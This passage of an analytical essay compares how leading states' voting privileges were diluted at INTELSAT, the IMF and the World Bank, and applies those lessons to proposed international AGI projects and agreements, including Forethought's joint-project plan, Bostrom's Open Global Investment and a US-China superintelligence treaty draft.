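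The United States could have kept its majority by waiting, but it let the majority go. Forethought's explanation is that the country had always expected to lose its dominant position. The American papers suggest a further reason. The United States wanted a single global system, and its draft would have forbidden members to use any other for international public traffic. Such a system is worth much less if other countries leave or send their calls another way, so the weaker members had some bargaining power. They also refused the ban. The final text only requires members to consult INTELSAT before setting up separate satellites for such traffic, and INTELSAT can respond only with recommendations.

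The United States also had less to fear from losing a vote than an AI leader might, because military and civilian uses are much harder to separate in AI than in satellites. The 1971 agreement does not apply to satellites used solely for national security, and armed forces built their own. Losing a vote could cost Comsat business or send a contract to a foreign manufacturer, but it could not affect American military communications.

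### The rules of 1971

The outcome on voting was considerably less favourable to the United States than its own proposals.

| | 1964 agreement | US proposals, 1967–69 | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed quotas, diluted by new members | Use, recalculated every year | Use, recalculated every year |
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 50% | 40% |
| Major decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 in some cases | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
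| Manager | Comsat | Comsat, with a change needing American consent in practice | Comsat for six years, then INTELSAT's own staff |
| Approval of treaty amendments | No procedure in the main agreement | Two-thirds of members, with 80% of the investment | Two-thirds of members with two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of members |

Use was easy to measure because members paid for it. On 1 March each year, INTELSAT calculated each member's share of all charges over the previous six months, and that percentage became that member's investment share. No one had to vote on the result. The leader could not stall by withholding data, because INTELSAT itself sent the bills.

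Only some uses of the satellites counted toward a member's votes. International public services counted, as did domestic links that crossed the sea or foreign territory, which helped the United States because of Hawaii and Alaska. Most other domestic services did not count.

When a member's share and votes fell, it received payment for the part of the system it gave up, valued at original cost less depreciation and debts. If the system were valued at $300 million, for example, a member that lost five percentage points would receive $15 million, and its share of any future investment would be five points lower. Members that lost votes therefore received compensation, which schedules that merely cancel votes do not provide.

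The formula left one way to hold on to votes. A member whose use had grown could ask not to take a larger investment share, and other members could volunteer to take the increase instead. A leader with money to spare could therefore slow the loss of its votes, but only when other members asked not to take larger shares.

A board of governors made most operating decisions. It had about twenty governors, each representing a large member or a group of smaller ones, and up to five more for regional groups with little investment. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. If American use came to 50% of the total and there were 21 governors, each of the other twenty would receive half a point from the ten excess points. A governor with 1% would rise to 1.5% and one with 10% to 10.5%, so the cap helped the smallest members most relative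 to their existing votes.

If the governors could not agree unanimously, they could pass a substantive decision in two ways. The first required at least four governors with two-thirds of all the votes, so the United States, with 40%, could block it alone. The second ignored vote shares and required the support of all but three governors, or 22 on a board of 25. To block a proposal under this second rule, the United States needed three other governors to oppose it too.

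The second route ended the United States' power to veto decisions alone on the first day of the new agreement, while it could still hold 40% of the votes. If the 1971 agreement had contained only the two-thirds rule, the veto would have lasted until the American share fell to a third, and nobody could have known in 1971 when that would be. A drafter who wants a leading state to keep a large vote share but lose its veto could use the same route.

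The rule had less practical effect than the arithmetic suggests. A proposal the United States opposed needed the support of nearly the whole board, and an abstention counted against it on either route. Because many American allies were members, the United States could presumably find three governors to side with it on most controversial questions. The rule therefore protected the other members mainly when the United States was almost completely isolated.

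As its share declined further, the United States needed partners to block the two-thirds route too. With 19% of the votes, it needed the support of governors who together held more than 14.3%. Three medium-sized allies could supply those votes and, with the United States, make up the four governors needed to block the second route.

The same idea kept the largest investors from vetoing amendments to the treaty. An amendment could take effect once 85% of all the states had approved it, even if members with more than a third of the investment refused to ratify it. The United States therefore could not demand better voting terms in return for allowing other amendments. Under the American draft, which required approval by members with 80% of the investment, the United States would have kept a veto over amendments until its share fell to 20%.

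Under the 1971 agreement, Comsat's management contract would end six years after the agreement entered into force, and it did end in 1979. INTELSAT's own director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat from then on, and the members had to adopt a permanent structure within five years. Delay did not help the leader this time, because the contract would run out whether or not the members had agreed on what should follow. Comsat could still hope for work afterwards, since the director general had to contract out technical functions as far as was practicable.

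### What brought the American share down

The table shows the American share and the rule that set it. The second and third rows give legal limits, so the actual share may have been above the floor before 1973 and below the cap afterward.

| Date | US vote share | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0% | A forecast of telephone traffic |
| 1964 to February 1973 | At least 50.6% | Dilution by new members, limited to 17% |
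| February 1973 | At most 40% | Measured use and the new cap |
| 1996 | 19% | Yearly recalculation from use |
| 2001 | The formula ends | INTELSAT becomes a private company |

The United States' voting share fell by 42 percentage points between 1964 and 1996. Admitting new members accounted for at most 10.4 points, because the floor prevented a larger drop. The change of agreement in February 1973 removed at least another 10.6 points at once. By then the share had fallen by at least 21 points, so the yearly recalculation accounted for at most half of the total decline, although it was the only part that worked automatically.

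It is harder to say how much the cap contributed to the 1973 drop. The cap cut the American vote below what the formula would have given only if American use was above 40% of the total. Otherwise, the share fell because real traffic replaced a forecast nearly ten years old. In 1967 the U.S. government had expected a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and use by 1969.

After 1973 the decline depended on how fast other countries' traffic grew relative to American traffic. If American use was exactly 40% of the total in 1973, a fall to 19% over 23 years means that the ratio of other members' use to American use grew about 2.8-fold, or roughly 4.6% a year. This could have happened without any drop in American use. Even if American traffic had tripled, its share would still have fallen to 19% if everyone else's traffic had grown to about eight and a half times its 1973 level.

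Reducing the United States' voting share took both the 1971 formula and faster growth in foreign traffic. Under the fixed quotas of 1964, the same growth in foreign traffic would have left the United States with its majority until 2001. Under the 1971 formula, it could have kept 40% indefinitely if traffic had grown equally fast everywhere. The other members took a risk when they accepted the formula, because it did not guarantee that the US share would fall below the cap. The risk was worth taking because the United States already had a large telephone network, while much of the world was still building one.

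The formula measured how much each member used INTELSAT's satellites, not whether it could build them, so the United States could have kept its entire technical lead and still lost votes. Forethought records that domestic satellite systems began to compete with INTELSAT in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Cables took much of the voice traffic between the places they connected, and INTELSAT turned to regions without them, which probably helped push the American share down. Regional satellites instead reduced their owners' votes. When a European member moved calls from INTELSAT to EUTELSAT, Europe's own system, it had fewer votes in INTELSAT because it used it less, even though it now depended less on American technology.

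## AI proposals with interim or diluted control

No known AI proposal from 2026 would end a leading state's veto on a stated date or cut its votes on a schedule. The closest is the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) for a joint AGI project modelled on INTELSAT. The United States would hold 52% of the equity under terms that are officially temporary. The paper's plain-English draft treaty is short and leaves several gaps, most of which favour the United States.

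### The equity and the votes

The plan's nine founding members are the United States; Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with it; and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to producing advanced chips. China could join later. Forethought does not make China a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse, and it leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join.

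Members would train frontier models only through the project or with its permission. Investors would receive profits in proportion to their equity, and member countries would also receive votes.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, reserved for them | Unclear |
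| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained models above a set size without permission nor attacked a member. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among these countries, and the other half is split according to population.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), excluding a would-be member, amending the treaty, and setting limits on the goals and behaviour that developers train into the AI. Those limits should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

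The draft's list of major decisions does not include permission to train. Members need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the project can change that threshold. Approving a run and changing the threshold both seem to be ordinary decisions. The United States could therefore approve a very large run by one of its own companies without anyone else's vote, as long as the company accepted checks that the model would not learn to automate AI research.

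If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would hold 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. Voting together, they could make any such decision even if every other country opposed it. The United States would need 14.7 percentage points from other members to reach two-thirds. Those members, with 48% between them, could pass nothing without the United States.

### How 52% could become two-thirds

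Companies and individuals may buy some of the 23%, but they get no votes. The draft does not settle whether their equity still counts towards the total from which the two-thirds is calculated. Suppose it drops out of the count, and companies buy the whole 23%. The voting equity is then 77%, and the US share of the votes is

52 / 77 = 67.5%.

The United States could then make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. If unsold equity also carries no votes, the United States would have the same 67.5% on the first day, before any of the 23% was sold.

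Other countries could end this majority cheaply. If they buy x points of equity, the US share becomes 52 / (77 + x), which falls below two-thirds once x exceeds 1. Forethought estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum from the 90% of equity that investors pay for, one point would cost about $11 billion.

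The US majority could be much harder to end if the reserved 10% of equity carries no votes. Votes follow equity in the draft, which suggests that the 10% does carry votes. But Forethought also lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive beyond those given to non-members in good standing. If the reserved equity has no votes, the United States starts with 52 / 67, or 77.6%, of the vote. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 points, nearly half of the equity on sale, before the United States needed another country's votes. At the same price, that would cost them over $120 billion.

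| Who buys the 23% | US vote share if the reserved 10% votes | US vote share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Half companies, half countries | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Only countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |

Newcomers can dilute the American share, but never below half, as in INTELSAT's interim years. How far it falls depends on who can afford to invest. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to invest, and most companies of that size are American. Other governments cannot use the shares these companies buy to outvote the United States.

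The drafters could close this gap by requiring two-thirds of all the equity, voting or not. Privately held equity would then work like a permanent abstention, and 52% would never be enough. However, if companies held 23%, countries with a little over 10% could block any major decision.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a simpler safeguard. Major decisions also need the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five other founders however much of the vote it held, and any four founders could block it. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission looks accidental, since the rule also appears in Forethought's detailed table of proposals.

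### Five years after AGI, or 2045

The draft describes the treaty as an interim arrangement. Definitive terms are due within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

Much therefore depends on who decides that AGI has arrived. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can, more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise. It acknowledges that this standard is much higher than some people have in mind. If the definition includes manual work, AI could surpass people at research and programming years before it counted as AGI.

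An expert committee decides the date "if necessary", but the draft has no rules on who appoints the experts, who may call on them or what majority they need. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably choose the committee. The United States has a simple majority in every version of the count, so it would choose the experts while having the most to gain from a late finding. The 2045 date limits that gain. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee never recognised it, the interim terms would last ten years too long.

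In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) suggests a trigger that is easier to check. Technical benchmarks would define the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, and a panel of experts would confirm when they had been met. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. This trigger starts a negotiation rather than ending anyone's votes, but drafters could use a similar one to start Forethought's five-year clock, and choosing the benchmarks in advance would leave the experts less room to delay.

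The larger gap is that the draft sets a deadline for agreeing on new terms but doesn't say what happens if the members miss it. The interim terms have no expiry date, so the natural reading is that they would continue, as INTELSAT's did. The United States could then keep its majority and its veto by rejecting every alternative. It could block an amendment, which needs two-thirds of the votes, because it always has more than a third, and it could decline to sign a new treaty. If it held two-thirds of the votes by itself, the draft's wording would also let it remove the deadline by amendment.

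The treaty might instead lapse at the deadline, which would hardly be better for the other members. The promise not to train frontier models elsewhere would end, half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the models would belong to an organisation no longer backed by a treaty. Forethought proposes kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover, but these do not determine who would govern the project after the treaty ended.

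A five-year interim period may also be too long. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, and that the first project to get there might gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. In that case, the project would make its most important decisions under the interim terms, so promises about later arrangements would do little to reassure a rival worried about those years.

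Forethought argues that the terms should be interim because designing a good world government for the time after AGI is very hard, and people will do it better later, after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. The terms were not made interim to reassure rivals that the American share would decline. Forethought's argument is a good reason to reopen the rules, but it does not imply that the American share should fall, and the definitive terms could even raise it.

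The same note recommends fixed voting weights during the interim period. Once AGI exists, a country might be able to increase its population very fast, for instance by creating digital citizens, and could then take over the project under one person, one vote. Giving every country one vote would give small countries far more votes per person than the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually bear little relation to the populations they were meant to represent. In effect, the plan resembles INTELSAT's fixed shares of 1964 rather than its yearly recalculation of 1971.

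### Doubts about a joint project

Forethought is very tentative about the plan, which it calls "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not intend to pursue this line of research. It published the plan because political sentiment could change suddenly and governments might then want a worked-out design. Its main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that an international bureaucracy might make worse decisions, and that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. It also concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

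The plan's author has since become more hesitant, partly because commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. If they do, centralizing development has less benefit.

Published criticism addresses joint AGI projects in general more than these voting clauses. Scher and colleagues reject every plan that would build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, including a joint project meant to prevent a race. On their view, how votes are distributed matters little if nobody can control the superintelligence. They do mention that a globally monitored project might follow a long halt.

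The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises more practical objections to an "Intelsat for AGI". Governments would have to raise enormous sums, negotiating a treaty would take time, and existing AI companies would probably resist. A treaty is also a weaker commitment than it looks, because under American law a later act of Congress can override it.

### Diluting control by selling shares

In 2025, Bostrom proposed an alternative called Open Global Investment. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including the governments of rival states. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this promise would have firmer legal backing than a treaty, because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue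 for that compensation.

Each time a company sells new voting shares to raise money, its founders' share of the vote is diluted. Their control can therefore shrink without a diplomatic conference or anyone having to approve a new distribution of power among states. The decline is not guaranteed, however, because it depends on how much capital the company needs and whether its owners agree to raise it by selling voting shares.

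The owners can also sell most of a company and keep control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, with the last class reserved for founders and other key parties. If the founders hold a single share with 1,000 votes and other investors hold 99 ordinary shares, the founders own 1% of the company and cast 91% of the votes. The number of ordinary shares would have to grow about tenfold before the founders lost their majority. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration. He would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread.

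For rival states, a bigger problem is that the leading state's control would come from hosting the company, not from owning shares. The United States could stop the company from training a model or selling a product even if foreigners owned every share. Bostrom describes the arrangement as something like a dual veto, in which a project needs the support of both the company and the host government. Selling shares dilutes control over only the company's veto. A foreign government might be allowed to hold as much as 20% of the company, but it would still have no vote on American regulation.

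Bostrom accepts that rivals might continue their own AGI projects even after investing heavily in an American one. He expects investment to reduce their urgency somewhat, and he thinks the fair comparison is with a purely American government project, which would give them neither votes nor profits. His model is meant for the period before full superintelligence, but it has no end date.

Critics doubt that any government, including the American one, could credibly promise to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom replies that this affects whether states will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable. He adds that strong demand for American financial assets shows investors still trust the country to keep its commitments. But that trust concerns ordinary bonds and shares, and a government would be far more tempted to break its promise to a company close to building AGI. Another objection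 is that the model would reward founders and early investors for work that increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the taxes did not amount to confiscation.

### Two vetoes with no end date

The agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would halt the most dangerous AI development, so there would be no joint project to control. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. The United States would have no more votes than China, but both countries' vetoes would be permanent.

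The Council could admit other countries if both existing members consented, and each new member would get its own veto. By Coleman's measures, the power of the United States to initiate action would fall from 1/3 with two members to 1/7 with three and 1/31 with five, while its power to prevent action would stay at 100%.

If the Council is deadlocked, the existing limits stay in place. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either side can block them. The veto here mostly lets each state restrain the other, whereas a veto in Forethought's project could protect the leader's freedom to act.

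Surprise inspections of suspicious sites are an exception because they need consensus in the Council. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. It also lets members take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, against a state that seems to be building superintelligence. The Council reviews these actions.

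Only the Council can amend the agreement, again by consensus. Other members may recommend changes, but the Council need not adopt them. The Council must hold a review conference with all members every three years, though Scher and colleagues think even this may be too infrequent given how fast AI changes. But the conference cannot change the rules, so holding it more often would not by itself weaken either veto.

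The draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change the limits on training, computing clusters or research if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either state can make the change lapse by withholding consent. Drafters could apply the same rule to a leader's extra votes, which would lapse unless the other members agreed to extend them.

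The agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems. Meeting these conditions would not end the restrictions automatically, so the United States and China would both have to agree to lift them.

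Scher and colleagues write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They do not specify which other countries should sit on the Council, because that would depend on each state's bargaining power. A middle-sized state would therefore sign without knowing whether it would ever get more than an invitation to the review conference.

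A member may withdraw from the agreement on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are meant to make Protective Actions against the departing state less likely to be needed, because the agreement depends on no state, member or not, building superintelligence. The terms would bind the United States more than most states, because it has the most chips to lose, but a state determined to leave might refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, pointing out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

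## Periodic reviews at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF reviews its members' quotas every five years, and these reviews can change members' votes, unlike the review conference that Scher and colleagues propose. Between 1944 and 2023 the IMF's governors completed sixteen general reviews, nine of which raised quotas. The members last agreed to redistribute quotas in 2010, and the United States has kept its veto throughout.

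### How a review works

The governors have to hold each review on time, but they need to propose new quotas only if they think a change is appropriate. They start from a formula that the members adopted in 2008, which Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, a report from Boston University, give as

calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

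Each variable is a member's percentage of the world total. GDP is a three-year average, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in local prices. Openness is a five-year average of a member's receipts from abroad plus its payments abroad, mostly for trade and income. Variability measures how much a member's foreign receipts and capital flows deviate from their trend over thirteen years, a rough guide to its potential need for a loan.

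The exponent of 0.95 narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted total is 20 times another's, its calculated share is only about 17 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, using the calculated shares as a guide. When they raise the total, they can divide the increase in proportion to existing quotas, divide it by the formula, or give special increases to particular members. In past reviews, they divided an average of 70% of the increase in proportion to existing quotas, which does not change any member's share.

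According to Colodenco and colleagues, the negotiators in 1944 chose the formula's variables and weights to reproduce the quota shares that the major economies had already agreed among themselves, so the formula was never a neutral measurement.

Votes follow quotas closely. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.5% of the total and slightly favour small countries. The United States has 17.43% of the quotas and about 16.5% of the votes.

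### Where the United States can stop one

Changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, and the United States holds more than 15%, so it can block any new distribution. Even after a change passes, the United States can refuse to let its own quota change, because no member's quota can change without that member's consent. US law requires the government to get approval from Congress before consenting to a larger US quota.

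The 2023 quota increase takes effect for any member only when members with 85% of all quotas have consented. Members other than the United States have less than 83% between them, so the United States can block the increase for everyone by withholding its consent. Without this condition, if every other member's quota rose by 50% and the American one stayed the same, the US share of the votes would fall to about 11.7% and the country would lose its veto.

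The 2010 reform also gave Congress the same power, because the package included an amendment about the IMF's executive board, and amendments also need approval from members with 85% of the votes. The governors approved the package in December 2010, but Congress did not pass it until December 2015. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could not pay for their larger quotas until then, according to the IMF's page on quotas and voting power.

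The delay lasted longer than the maximum interval between reviews, even though the reform took little voting power from the United States, which kept about 16.5% of the votes and its veto. A leading state's negotiators may sincerely accept a smaller share and still be unable to put it into effect.

### Eighty years of American votes

The figures in the table come from Leech, Gold and Petróczy.

| Date | US share of IMF votes |
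|---|---|
| 1946 | About 33% |
| 1969 | About 22% |
| 1976, before the agreed cut | 20.75% |
| 1976, after the agreed cut | 19.96% |
| 1996 | 17.8% |
| 1999 | 17.55% |
| 2025 | 16.49% |

The US voting share halved between 1946 and 2025, but two-thirds of the fall came by 1969. The share fell by about half a percentage point a year from 1946 to 1969, and by about 0.04 points a year from 1999 to 2025. At the later rate, it would reach 15% in the early 2060s.

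New members probably explain much of the early fall. The IMF had 45 members at its creation and has 191 now, and each newcomer brought basic votes as well as a quota. Colodenco and colleagues note that basic votes rose from 11.3% of the total to about 16% in the late 1950s, because countries joined while existing quotas stayed the same. This kind of dilution, which INTELSAT's founders limited to 17%, happened without any review. Once most countries had joined, a further fall required members to agree to redistribute quotas, and the decline slowed. The higher threshold of 85% protected the veto in the meantime.

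### Would the formula end the veto?

GlobalCapital's report that the existing formula would cut the US share by about 2.5 points, and so end the veto, is easy to check. Using the IMF's 2024 data, Colodenco and colleagues put the American calculated quota share at 14.78%. Basic votes take up 5.5% of the total, so quotas determine the other 94.5%, and the United States would have

0.945 × 14.78% + 0.03% = 14.0%

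of the votes, where the 0.03% is its own basic votes. That is 2.5 points less than it has now and a full point below the veto line. To keep its veto, it would need a calculated quota share of more than 15.84%.

The IMF's *Updated IMF Quota Data* (2025) has since extended the figures by one year, to 2023. The extra year changes the three-year average of GDP only modestly and the longer averages even less, so it is unlikely to have closed a gap of that size.

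The report is therefore right about the formula, but it describes a redistribution of all quotas. Reviews normally apply the formula only to new quotas, if they apply it at all. The next table shows how slowly the American share would then fall, assuming that every review raises quotas by 50% and the US calculated share stays at 14.78%.

| How members divide the quotas | US votes after one review | Reviews until the veto ends |
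|---|---|---|
| All new quotas in proportion to old ones | 16.5% | It never ends |
| 30% of new quotas by the formula | 16.2% | Nine |
| All new quotas by the formula | 15.7% | Three |
| All quotas, old and new, by the formula | 14.0% | One |

The second row is close to the historical average but slightly overstates the formula's role, because some of the remaining 30% went to members chosen for other reasons. Nine reviews at five-year intervals would take 45 years. Even if every new quota followed the formula, the veto would survive two reviews.

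The formula also has less support than its effect on the United States would suggest. A full realignment would raise China's quota share from 6.4% to 14.6%, still just short of a veto. But other developing countries together would lose a quarter of a percentage point, and the poorest quarter of members would drop from 3.4% of the quotas to 2.9%. Luxembourg and Ireland would each gain more than Indonesia, because the formula counts openness, which favors countries that a lot of money passes through. In total, 56 members would gain noticeably and 70 would lose. China has a strong case for more votes, but a proposal that lowers the combined share of sub-Saharan Africa and that of Latin America would have difficulty winning an 85% majority.

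Reformers have responded with proposals that preserve the American veto. Colodenco and colleagues want more votes for developing countries, but they count a proposal as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China doesn't get one. One of their formulas drops openness and reserves. It would raise the quota share of developing countries other than China from 32.0% to 36.2% while leaving the United States above the veto line. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques recommend this formula in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. Colodenco and colleagues also calculate that basic votes could rise to 14.3% of the total before the United States lost its veto.

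This is a realistic approach for a proposal that needs a veto holder's approval, and it offers the poorer members some real gains, but it means the veto is no longer under review. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power".

### From a deadline to a set of principles

The IMF's fifteenth review ended in 2020 without changing quotas. In December 2023, IMF members finished the sixteenth by raising every quota by 50%, which left each member's share unchanged. They acknowledged that shares needed to change, and asked the executive board to develop possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025.

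They abandoned that deadline before it arrived. In April 2025 the IMF's steering committee of finance ministers and central bankers moved the work to spring 2026 and asked only for "a set of principles to guide future discussions". *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025), by the Bretton Woods Project, a critical monitor of the IMF and World Bank, called this a downgrade. That seems right, since the board now had to give members general aims instead of options for changing the shares.

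In April 2026, the committee endorsed the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026), which contains eight principles but no formula, target shares or date. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest members, and reforms should be "pragmatic, gradual" and widely acceptable. Formulas should guide the shares, along with any other considerations members find relevant. Each review should avoid "excessive change" in any one member's share.

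The principles do not define "excessive". China could argue that they require a large increase, since no other member's share is so far below its calculated share. The United States could cite the same paragraph to argue that a loss of 2.65 points in one review would be excessive, as would a gain of 8.2 points for China. The preamble acknowledges that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, but they have agreed to work on a new one.

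Under the last principle, members should carry out completed reforms "in a timely manner". The United States had not yet done so for the 2023 increase, even though that increase leaves every member's share unchanged. The journalist David Lawder (2026) reported that an American spending bill passed in March 2026 without the necessary approval, and that the request then reappeared in an appendix to the president's next budget. In May the IMF's board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). The same decision extended the consent period for the 2010 increases, which at least one member had evidently still not accepted.

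Before the April meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to seek approval from Congress for the 2023 increase (*Statement by Mr. Bessent*, 2026). He also wrote that future reviews must rest on the IMF's need for resources and that any realignment must use a new formula. At the October annual meetings in Bangkok, he repeated that approval was still being sought and said the IMF "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026).

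Together these positions leave little room for the American share to fall. If reviews depend on a need for money and the IMF has enough, there is no reason to create new quotas, which are the usual way to change the shares. If members did want to realign the shares, they would first have to agree on a formula, and the United States could reject any distribution based on it. Bessent said that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy but did not say which formula would achieve this, and the United States can support the aim indefinitely without accepting any particular numbers.

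At the Bangkok meeting, the United States also had a small influence on the committee's wording without a formal vote. It wanted the committee's statement to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026). The committee's April statement had listed artificial intelligence among the risks to financial stability. In the October statement, whose wording all members accepted, the United States got that term replaced, though with "advanced intelligence technologies" rather than its preferred name.

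The seventeenth review is due to end in 2028, according to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques. If members agree on a realignment then, it will be the first in eighteen years, and governments will still have to consent to it.

### The World Bank's reviews

At the World Bank, a member's votes depend mostly on how many shares it buys in the Bank's capital. The Bank also reviews the distribution of shares every five years, and since 2018 it has had its own formula. GDP counts for 80%, and contributions to the International Development Association, the arm that helps the poorest countries, count for 20%. Rich donors therefore earn votes by giving money, which partly offsets the faster growth of poorer economies.

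The 2015 and 2020 reviews did not meaningfully change the balance of power, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025). During preparations for the 2025 review, much of the discussion concerned a benchmark for votes at the International Finance Corporation. The option with the broadest support among the executive directors was to keep using the distribution of shares at the Bank's main lending arm, which is itself unequal.

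The 2025 review had ended by April 2026, apparently without a realignment. Bessent welcomed its conclusion and supported "practical, low-cost efforts" to give low-income countries more say. He wanted them to take up the shares the Bank had allocated to them in 2018. His position partly explains the outcome. Shifting votes requires new shares that someone must pay for, and the United States, the largest shareholder, was asking for neither a capital increase nor a new distribution. The Bank's founding agreement also entitles each member to buy enough of any general increase to keep its percentage of shares, so even a capital increase might not shift votes.

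Earlier reforms had also been small. The political economists Vestergaard and Wade compare them with the growth in low- and middle-income countries' share of world income, which they report rose from 14% in the early 1990s to 58% in 2015. The 14% looks too low, since Colodenco and colleagues put the share of emerging and developing economies at 35% as early as the 1980s, also at purchasing power parity. The 14% may be a figure at market exchange rates, and the actual increase was probably closer to 20 percentage points than 44.

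In an earlier paper, *Protecting Power* (2013), Vestergaard and Wade found that the World Bank's 2010 reform raised the voting share of low- and middle-income countries only from about 35% to 38%. The Bank had announced a figure of 47%, but for a broader group of "developing and transition" countries that included several rich ones. Judging a declining privilege by the votes of "other members" therefore requires checking which members are counted.

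### Why influence shifts faster in some institutions

*Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), by the political scientist Phillip Lipscy, offers an explanation for such differences. Lipscy argues that rising states get more influence when they have good alternatives to an institution, because the established powers must then give them more votes to keep them involved. If no real alternative exists, the established powers can refuse, and the old distribution of votes survives long after the states' relative economic weight has changed.

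How easily countries can find an alternative to an institution depends on the work it does. A lender for financial crises is hard to replace because it needs enormous reserves and works better when nearly every country belongs. Development lending is easier to replace because governments can borrow from regional banks, donor countries or private investors, and a rising power can found its own bank.

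The IMF and World Bank are useful to compare because they began together, with almost the same members and similar voting rules. Lipscy finds that voting shares at the World Bank have followed changes in economic weight more closely than those at the IMF, as his theory predicts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two institutions also differ in how they raise money and in what their members want from them. Even at the Bank, recent reviews show that voting shares can be very slow to adjust.

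China's experience is a harder case for the theory. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China led in founding, opened in January 2016, the same month that the IMF's delayed amendment took effect. The new bank gave China a better outside option in development lending, yet the World Bank's next two reviews seem to have changed voting shares little. An outside option may help a rising state most while the option is only a threat, because a state that has built its own institution has less reason to fight for votes in the old one.

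Lipscy's argument implies that states far behind the leader in AI would have little leverage in a review during the years when the leader's privilege mattered most, because their outside options would be poor. They could press for better terms if they caught up or built a credible rival body, but by then the leader's privilege would matter less to them. INTELSAT avoided this problem by adjusting members' votes every year to match their use of the system, without a new bargain.

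### The case for moving slowly

Defenders of this slow pace have some good reasons. The IMF lends money that its members provide, and the governments that supply most of the usable funds will want to know that borrowers cannot vote themselves easy loans. A sudden shift of votes could make those governments less willing to contribute. Under the Diriyah principles, a voice in the IMF brings responsibilities as well as rights, and reforms must support its "financial and operational soundness".

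Gradual change also protects some weak members. A country's quota determines how many votes it has, how much it can borrow and how many special drawing rights it receives. If the IMF immediately applied its quota formula in full, many of the poorest countries would lose both votes and access to money. Separating these functions would solve the problem, and Colodenco and colleagues suggest considering it, but members would have to agree to that too.

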